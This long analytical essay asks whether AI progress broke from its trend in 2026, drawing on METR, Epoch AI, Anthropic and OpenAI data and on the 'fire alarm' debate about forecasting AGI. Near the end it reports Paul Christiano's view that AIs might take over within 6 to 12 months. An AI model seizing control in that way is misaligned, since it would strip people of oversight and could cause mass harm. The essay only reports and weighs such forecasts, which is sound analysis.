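In May 2026, the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* put the probability of being in a high-growth period at 57 percent using output per hour, but at only 21 percent using a broader measure that also accounts for equipment and other resources. Its economists found a similar disagreement when they reran their model with data ending in 1997, which they consider a reason for cautious optimism. It is a weak reason, because a mixed signal may not be followed by a boom. In the Cleveland Fed's estimates, the probability of fast growth also rose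 in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and no sustained boom followed either time.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, recognised the boom of the 1990s without waiting for the statistics. According to the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), he distrusted the official figures because companies were investing so heavily in computers, so he looked at what individual businesses were doing. Shops, for example, were using software to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using satellite navigation to reduce empty journeys. Greenspan argued that the economy could grow faster without causing inflation, and the central bank held off raising interest rates. Evidence from businesses can arrive years before the national figures, but companies can misjudge what a new technology is doing for them, and a single success does not show how often the approach works.

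Even recessions, which are usually much sharper changes, take time to confirm. The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates American recessions announced on 1 December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. In 2020 the economy shrank so suddenly that the committee needed only four months, but the recession had already ended. The committee waits until it is unlikely to have to change a date, so a forecaster willing to risk false alarms could have acted sooner.

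### Warnings before a break

All these methods look for a break that has already begun. Some systems may show signs beforehand. A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, and then suddenly turn murky. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues describe how such a system may recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. They call this critical slowing down.

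Suppose that a fraction φ of any disturbance remains after a month, and that random shocks with variance s² keep arriving. The variance of the system's fluctuations is then:

variance = s² / (1 − φ²)

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. Successive readings also become more alike, because more of each disturbance carries over into the next month. An observer could notice both changes while the average was still normal.

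The method requires a system that returns to balance after a disturbance and approaches its tipping point slowly compared with its recovery time. It also requires frequent measurements over a long period to show the fluctuations changing. These fluctuations give no warning of a sudden shock from outside the system.

Technology rarely meets these conditions. A metric that keeps rising has no stable level to return to. An observer could study its deviations from the trend instead, but if shocks are permanent, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, φ is already 1 and recovery cannot become slower. Annual records also contain too few readings. The atomic bomb overtook chemical explosives but did not develop from them, so there was no reason for their power to fluctuate more as physicists got closer to building the bomb.

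Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago is a better candidate, because it had a real threshold. If each neutron leads on average to m new ones, and m is below 1, a neutron from an outside source eventually produces a total of 1/(1 − m) neutrons, counting itself. The total is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers to the reactor, so they could predict roughly which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. This worked because they knew the mechanism and could measure how close the reactor was to the threshold. For a technology that helps to improve itself, the nearest equivalent would be to measure how much each improvement speeds up the next one, which could reveal an approaching break before the trend bends.

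## Is AI progress breaking from its trend now?

On several measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. A new method may have given every model a one-off lift, or each year may now bring more progress than it used to. Developers may also have got better at improving AI on the kinds of task researchers know how to score. Evidence published between April and December 2026 makes some of these explanations more likely than others.

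### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tracked four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric, from a single straight line to a hyperbola.

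They judged the curves mainly by how well they forecast. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, compared its forecast with scores from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This test penalises a flexible curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly, as the combined formula did in Nagy and colleagues' comparison.

On three of the metrics, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so these metrics show both a level jump and a slope change.

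This is stronger evidence than a bend picked out on a finished chart, because the researchers split the models by type instead of looking for the date that gave the sharpest bend. They also checked that the result did not come from companies releasing models more often, which can make steady progress look faster.

The study doesn't show how fast progress will be from now on, because several accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines and imply very different futures. It also doesn't prove that reasoning caused the change. In the same few months, developers began using much more computing power to answer each question, and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

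On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML V2 data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected. The three metrics on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The study is good evidence of acceleration in this kind of work but provides little evidence about anything else.

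### The time horizon and its margin of error

METR originally estimated that the time horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it based this on only six models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update with more models put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

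Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several leading models. The last column of the table shows the doubling time that each pair of estimates implies:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
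| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was a major reason AI seemed to be speeding up, but its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, a seven-month doubling time would give 5.4 hours by February 2026, and a doubling time of three and a half months would give 9.8. Both are inside the interval, so we can't tell from this model alone which trend is right. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its ability.

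Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. That is a good reason to distrust the last row. But the doubling time had already shortened between o1 and GPT-5, when METR still had many tasks the models could not do.

Gary Marcus made a different complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May after METR estimated that Claude Mythos could complete 16-hour tasks. He points out that the time horizon covers only software tasks and requires a model to succeed only half the time. An employer usually needs a much higher success rate. But METR's graph for 80 percent success has the same general shape at a lower level, so a stricter standard changes the estimate of what AI can do more than the estimate of how fast it is improving.

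In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### One model, two slopes

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how much an estimate of acceleration can depend on the date chosen for the break. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes some internal benchmarks. Until Mythos, the scores had risen along a nearly straight line. Anthropic then calculated the change in slope with the break at two different models. The last column of the table multiplies each new slope by the time from that model to Mythos:

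| Break at | Old slope (points a year) | New slope | Speed-up | Rise by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 10.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 11.3 points |

Both lines rise by about 11 points, one over more than four months and the other over two months. Most of the difference between the speed-ups of 1.86 and 4.28 therefore comes from the starting date.

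On Anthropic's chart, Mythos scored roughly 8 points more than Opus 4.6, when two months at the old pace would have added 2.6. The remaining 5.4 points could have been a one-off jump, worth about four months of ordinary progress, rather than the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was back on the old trend line. That slightly favours a one-off jump, although Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos could help with it.

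There were also ordinary explanations for a jump. Anthropic's models had trailed on the public index, so it may partly have been catching up. Marcus cites a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos is not far from the index's trend. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. If a company uses two years' growth in training compute on one model, it gets the second year's gain early and has less to gain the next year.

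Anthropic kept the details secret, but it attributed the improvement to human research and said that AI had not helped significantly. So in April there was little reason to think that AI was already accelerating its own development.

### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

A better way to measure AI's effect is to count discoveries, whether or not AI helped make them. In August 2026, METR collected public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether their pace changed around January 2026.

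The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table covers four sources, including cURL, a program for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic:

| Source | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
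| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

These increases are too large and too widespread to be noise. But AI gets credit for only a small share of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft, either because people did not mention using it or because they were also searching harder by other means. A surge in searching can turn up many more flaws even if the tools have stopped improving, and Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million worth of free access to Mythos for finding and fixing flaws.

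The practical effect was also smaller than the counts suggest. One company that tracks attacks found that reported vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while those known to have been exploited rose by 10 percent. But exploitation can come months or years after a report, so this gap may narrow.

In mathematics, METR found a likely but weaker acceleration. Mathematicians posted 743 new papers on combinatorics in July, up from 377 in January, though a paper need not contain an important discovery. AI had also helped solve three problems from famous lists of open questions. On one of these lists, compiled by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two problems a year had previously been solved.

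The evidence is now much stronger. The Riemann hypothesis was still open when METR published its note. In November Levent Alpöge released the proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. At the earlier average of less than one a year, we would expect most six-month periods to bring no solutions.

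Only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a computer can look for by trying many cases. Counterexamples made up a quarter of the results that people had found in the past decade. A better reason for caution is that AI companies have chosen to spend heavily on famous problems. At 32 every six months, the remaining 68 problems would also last only about 13 months, so this count must slow soon, however capable AI becomes.

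METR found no such change in optimisation, the work of making programs and algorithms more efficient. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the pace has not increased. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, competitors have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019. Five of the improvements are credited to AI, but they account for a fairly small share of the total.

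This result is surprising, because optimisation is closer to AI research than number theory is, and a computer can easily check whether a program has become faster. METR called it "somewhat of a puzzle". AI companies may be keeping their best improvements private. OpenAI, for example, has said that work by its GPT-5.6 Sol model made text generation over 15 percent more efficient. If most such gains are not published, public records will not show the kind of acceleration that matters most for AI progress.

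### Inside Anthropic

METR's next study used private data from Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's benchmark results, training methods and use of computing power, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress in one. METR based its overall estimate of a doubling partly on this result.

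The study largely resolved the question Mythos had left open. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that the scores of released models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. But METR could also see models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. A single jump no longer fits the scores when these models are included.

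Part of the change may still be a jump. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with a jump at Mythos and a slope after it 1.63 times the old one, and found that this matched the data quite well. Before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 that left out the newest models. The central estimate therefore depends on how one treats a few recent points, but the slope becomes steeper in each of these versions.

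Other choices change the estimate more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores implied, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Either way, a doubling at Anthropic is not evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

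Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two further doubts that METR itself raised. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 percent higher than in those years, progress would have sped up by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

#### How much of it is due to AI?

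METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, as METR guessed, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

This guess is much less certain than the estimate of the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the slope first changed. For AI to explain most of the speed-up by October 2026, its contribution must have grown while the other causes faded or stayed small. That is plausible because the models had improved so much, but the index alone cannot confirm it.

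The direct evidence on productivity is poor. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

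Randomised experiments would be more convincing, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 20 percent longer with AI tools in the first half of 2025. When METR began a larger experiment that August, many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the results would understate the benefit.

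#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary study. Even the missing evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it. But there is no sign that Anthropic pushed METR towards a dramatic conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated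 the acceleration.

### OpenAI's falling loss

Pretraining loss avoids one weakness of benchmark indices. Developers measure it before they train a model to do particular tasks, so they cannot improve it simply by training the model on tasks like those in a benchmark. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 go back to GPT-3.5 and were all measured on the same sample of code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

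The ratio of seven is misleading because the first line averages two very different periods. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out at most a year later, in March 2023. It then barely changed for almost three years, and according to thezvi, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The recent fall is much faster than the change in those three years, but at most about twice as fast as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was at least 0.08 a year.

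This pattern suggests an overhang. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved this and benefited all at once from the research and computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president had described a model finished around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, as two years of research coming together.

A backlog could be large enough to account for the fall. If the loss had kept falling by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026. The model that began solving open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76, so OpenAI was still above that line. This comparison is generous to gw, because the loss should get harder to reduce as it approaches its unknown minimum, and nobody should have expected a straight line to last that long.

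OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR estimates that AI played a much larger role at Anthropic. Both could be right, because they concern different companies and different parts of training.

#### Could the bend be an artefact?

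The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured the loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this concern on his blog, thezvi, doubts that explanation. One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this.

The loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer needed 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. This difference could hide several years of slow improvement and make the old slope look flatter than it was, but it could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

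OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small, which limits how far the result applies to other kinds of text. But it tested every model on the same sample, so an unlucky choice would not by itself create a sudden bend. A more serious possibility is that recent models were trained on code that happened to resemble the test.

Microsoft provided a partial check by measuring its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and much lower than GPT-4's. This result from a different company makes an error peculiar to OpenAI less likely. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Companies use different test data, so a similar direction is more informative than the exact levels.

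### What the indices may have in common

The agreement between the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it looks. Both rely heavily on well-defined tasks whose answers are easy to check, and developers train their models on such tasks. If that training improves test scores more than it improves other work, both metrics will start rising faster at the same time.

Whether an index shows progress accelerating also depends on its scale. Suppose models gained 10 points last year and 15 this year. That is an acceleration only if a point represents the same amount of ability at the top of the scale as lower down. IQ has the same problem, since going from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index defines its points using a mathematical model of how success varies with difficulty, and a different model could remove the apparent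 acceleration or make it larger.

Pretraining loss does not have these flaws, but we can't use it to confirm what the indices showed in 2024 and 2025, because the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was flat in those years. Reasoning and reinforcement learning improved the models then without making them better at predicting text. The first bend therefore probably came from the training that follows pretraining, and the second from pretraining itself.

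### Does real work show the same speed-up?

Real jobs are messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this makes the usual charts badly misleading. Using data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, Naam finds that in practice it can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data or the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

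Other evidence supports the first of these claims. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who reads a benchmark score as the share of a job that AI can do will therefore expect far too much.

The claim about growth also seriously challenges forecasts that assume benchmark trends carry over to real work. It is less useful for deciding whether progress has sped up, because growth can be slower than a forecast and still faster than in the past. Naam's comparison covers only four months, and there is no similar record from 2023 or 2024 to compare it with. People may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its measured success.

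Revenue at least measures what customers will pay for. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Much of this apparent break from trend probably came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, which can make combined growth accelerate even if no company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI grew 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold if Anthropic started the year with a tenth of it, and 6.8-fold if it started with half.

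### A jump, a faster slope or a break in effects?

The evidence for a level jump is strongest for reasoning models in 2024, because the jump appears in three metrics and accounting for it helps to forecast later data. Mythos probably brought another, smaller jump at Anthropic. There is also good evidence for a steeper trend in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, where the pace has probably at least doubled since 2023. At Anthropic, the pace has more likely than not increased further since late 2025, but the size of that increase is uncertain, and how much AI contributed to it is even less certain. For most other work, there is too little evidence to tell whether progress has accelerated.

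None of these changes is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, it would have reached 2 hours 40 minutes in February 2026. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours was about 15 months ahead of that trend, but AI Impacts counts only leaps of at least ten years. At twice the old pace, progress would gain one extra year each year, so it would take a decade to get ten years ahead.

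Some of AI's effects have already passed that mark. Resolving 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in mathematics took six months. At the average rate from 1992 to 2025, it would have taken more than 34 years, so the count is over 33 years ahead of its trend. Gradual progress can also produce this kind of break.

OpenAI's next models should help show whether its faster progress came only from a backlog. The company expects new abilities when its models' loss reaches about 0.70. Falling to that level from 0.76 would take less than five months at the pace of 2026, nine months at the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nearly three years at the average pace before February 2026.

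## Why do observers disagree about the same evidence?

Two people can accept every published figure on AI progress and still disagree about whether its trend has broken, because they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the trend has broken than if it hasn't. Suppose the ratio for a new set of results is 20. Someone who thought a break 1 percent likely starts with odds of 1 to 99, which become 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. Someone who thought it 10 percent likely starts with odds of 1 to 9, which become 20 to 9, or about 69 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but only the second now thinks a break is probable.

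| Starting belief | Evidence 2 times likelier | 20 times likelier | Two independent results, each 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% | 99.8% |

More evidence brings the two observers closer together only if it is independent. A second benchmark index built from similar tasks adds much less than the last column implies.

People also disagree about the likelihood ratio itself. In November 2025, Anthropic published a survey in which the heaviest users of one of its models typically said that it had doubled their productivity. In a discussion in *wunan's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader saw little evidence against a dramatic acceleration. Another didn't believe the figure, because METR's experiment with programmers had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In the table, someone who starts at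 10 percent but gives the evidence a ratio of only 2 ends up at 18 percent. That is close to the result for the person who started at 1 percent and applied the full ratio, so the two would agree for the moment, though for quite different reasons.

Some disagreements are only about definitions, since one person may be forecasting an AI that can do AI research and another an AI that can do every office job. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions.

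### Three ways to misjudge a trend

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a short series of exponentially growing figures and asked them to predict its value for 1979. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct answer. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people in such experiments predicted as if they were applying a constant growth factor that was much too small. If the true factor was r, they used roughly r^β, with β typically below 0.2. At a β of 0.2, someone who has watched a quantity double every year expects it to double once in the next five years instead of five times.

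Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made a much smaller error when growth was presented as falling figures instead of rising ones. A report on crowding could do this by giving the land per person instead of the people per square kilometre.

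These experiments count any answer below the exponential as an error, but real growth often levels off, so a low forecast can be sensible if the forecaster has a reason to expect that. The bias can also make people see breaks that aren't there. Someone who expects AI to improve each year by the same amount as the year before will be surprised every year by steady exponential growth.

Hindsight has the opposite effect and makes real surprises look predictable. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told each group that a different ending had really happened. Each group tended to rate its ending as more likely, given the account, than people who had been told no ending did. The effect remained even when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. The best protection is a forecast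 written down in advance. Anyone who now feels that AI was obviously about to solve a Millennium Prize Problem can compare that feeling with the median expert forecast of a 20 percent chance by 2030.

The third habit is to raise the standard once a machine has met it. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the tasks that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close. AI has since managed them all, but few people took any of these successes as the sign. The evidence for this habit is historical rather than experimental, and the habit is harder to call a bias.

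Eliezer Yudkowsky partly defends raising the standard after a machine meets it. Suppose that researchers think ten tasks are equally hard but are wrong about some of them. Machines will probably do the easiest ones first, so the first successes will tend to be the tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, we learned something about computers, but also that a program could play chess well with methods that were of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's success was different because its methods were more general. This suggests that it is fair to raise the standard if the machine succeeded by a method that works only on that task. That reason for discounting Deep Blue's win is hard to apply to Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since Claude models also write software and answer questions about almost everything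 else.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no event before AGI arrives will make everyone agree that it is close. He starts from an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three students were in the room together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10 percent of the time.

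If the three students in each group had acted independently, each with a 75 percent chance of reporting, at least one would have reported in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). At least one did so in only 38 percent, so being in a group made students much less likely to report, though eight groups are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each person stays outwardly calm while checking whether the others are worried, so they all reassure one another. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

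Yudkowsky expects AI to produce plenty of smoke and no alarm. He gives several reasons:

- Even the people who make a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1939, three years before his reactor in Chicago worked, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Everybody else knew less than he did.
- AI researchers spend their time on whatever is difficult with current tools. Their work will therefore always feel hard, however close they are to AGI.
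- Confident statements that AGI is far away may not come from any model of progress. At one conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly couldn't do within two years. There was a silence, then two hesitant answers.

A commenter under the essay used a die to show that Fermi's mistake need not have been a bias. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. A reasonable forecaster can therefore expect a long wait up to the end. This excuses the forecaster but supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it means we can't infer much about how far off a technology is from how far off it feels.

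The record since 2017 partly supports him. In June 2026, the median expert in one survey still put AGI around 2050, and by November some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. He seems to have been less right that people's knowledge would hardly change until very near the end, since the evidence of 2026 shifted some careful forecasters' estimates by several years.

### Acting without an alarm

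Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that people don't usually need an alarm to act, and often ignore one. In a British television version of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm mostly waited to be told what to do, and left promptly when a person in a vest told them. A 1979 fire in a Manchester Woolworths killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

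Grace also questions what Latané and Darley's results show. A group might respond less because its members sensibly pool their impressions, and nobody has shown that the people who sat alone judged real dangers better. The students who stayed said they had decided it wasn't fire, not that they had been embarrassed. They proposed steam, air-conditioning vapour and even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too. Fear of looking foolish can't easily explain this, because those others couldn't see what they did.

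Yudkowsky's explanation still plausibly accounts for part of the effect, since people may not know or admit that they are embarrassed. But if embarrassment is only one cause, removing it would not be enough to make everyone act.

Grace also argues from dangers that built up slowly. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer, and others investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain gases were damaging it, and several countries then restricted those gases. Concern about recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) also began with a few people and grew despite opposition from other scientists, until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. Concern about climate change spread without any single event that settled the matter. In each case people traded impressions, someone risked looking foolish, and the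 next person found it easier to speak.

These examples show that an alarm isn't necessary, but also that acting without one can take years. The international treaty on ozone came in 1987, eleven years after the academy's report. If AI progress is accelerating, there may be much less time than that, and Grace concedes that the usual process is not obviously adequate.

Grace therefore suggests ways to speed it up. People could discuss a worry in pairs before they raise it in a large meeting. They could cite evidence that doesn't depend on their own anxiety, such as a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with authority to halt a project. People could also build a fire alarm for AI by choosing a measurable signal in advance and deciding who must do what when it appears.

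### What insiders can see

The students in the smoke experiment could all see the smoke, but the most informative evidence about AI is inside a few companies. Anthropic's staff work with models that the public has never used, and the public version of METR's November study omits most of its best evidence. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the omissions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the omitted material was commercially sensitive and useful to other developers.

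Even a company's summary of its own position can depend on the audience. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence may have been literally true, but readers would have learned more from "about two". However, Anthropic also said privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

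Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate progress and to play it down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. Evidence of dangerous progress might bring regulation, but it would also support the chief executive's call in September for the whole industry to slow down. So it's hard to correct for the company's interests by assuming that it does one or the other.

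METR needs AI companies' permission to see their data. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR would now require someone in that position to withdraw. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The people who issue the most alarming warnings also form a small circle. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Agreement within this circle should therefore count for less than agreement between strangers. Critics have interests too, since someone known for doubting AI has a reputation to protect.

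### Reactions in November 2026

According to thezvi, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that can do all of AI research from about 2030 to 2027 after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. He and his colleagues now put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They named METR's study as the largest single reason.

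Such a big change makes sense for people who had expected something else. The group's earlier model gave this much acceleration less than a 4 percent chance. If a rival model had given it a 50 percent chance, the study would favour the rival by more than 12 to 1, assuming METR's uncertain estimate is right.

Christiano, who had long argued for a comparatively gradual takeoff, went further. He gave three days of lectures that month, called for a pause until safety and security are much better, and told an interviewer that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. It also notes that most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely to be a few years away.

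Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says the companies had been describing this acceleration for months, and Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. He was surprised that others were surprised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

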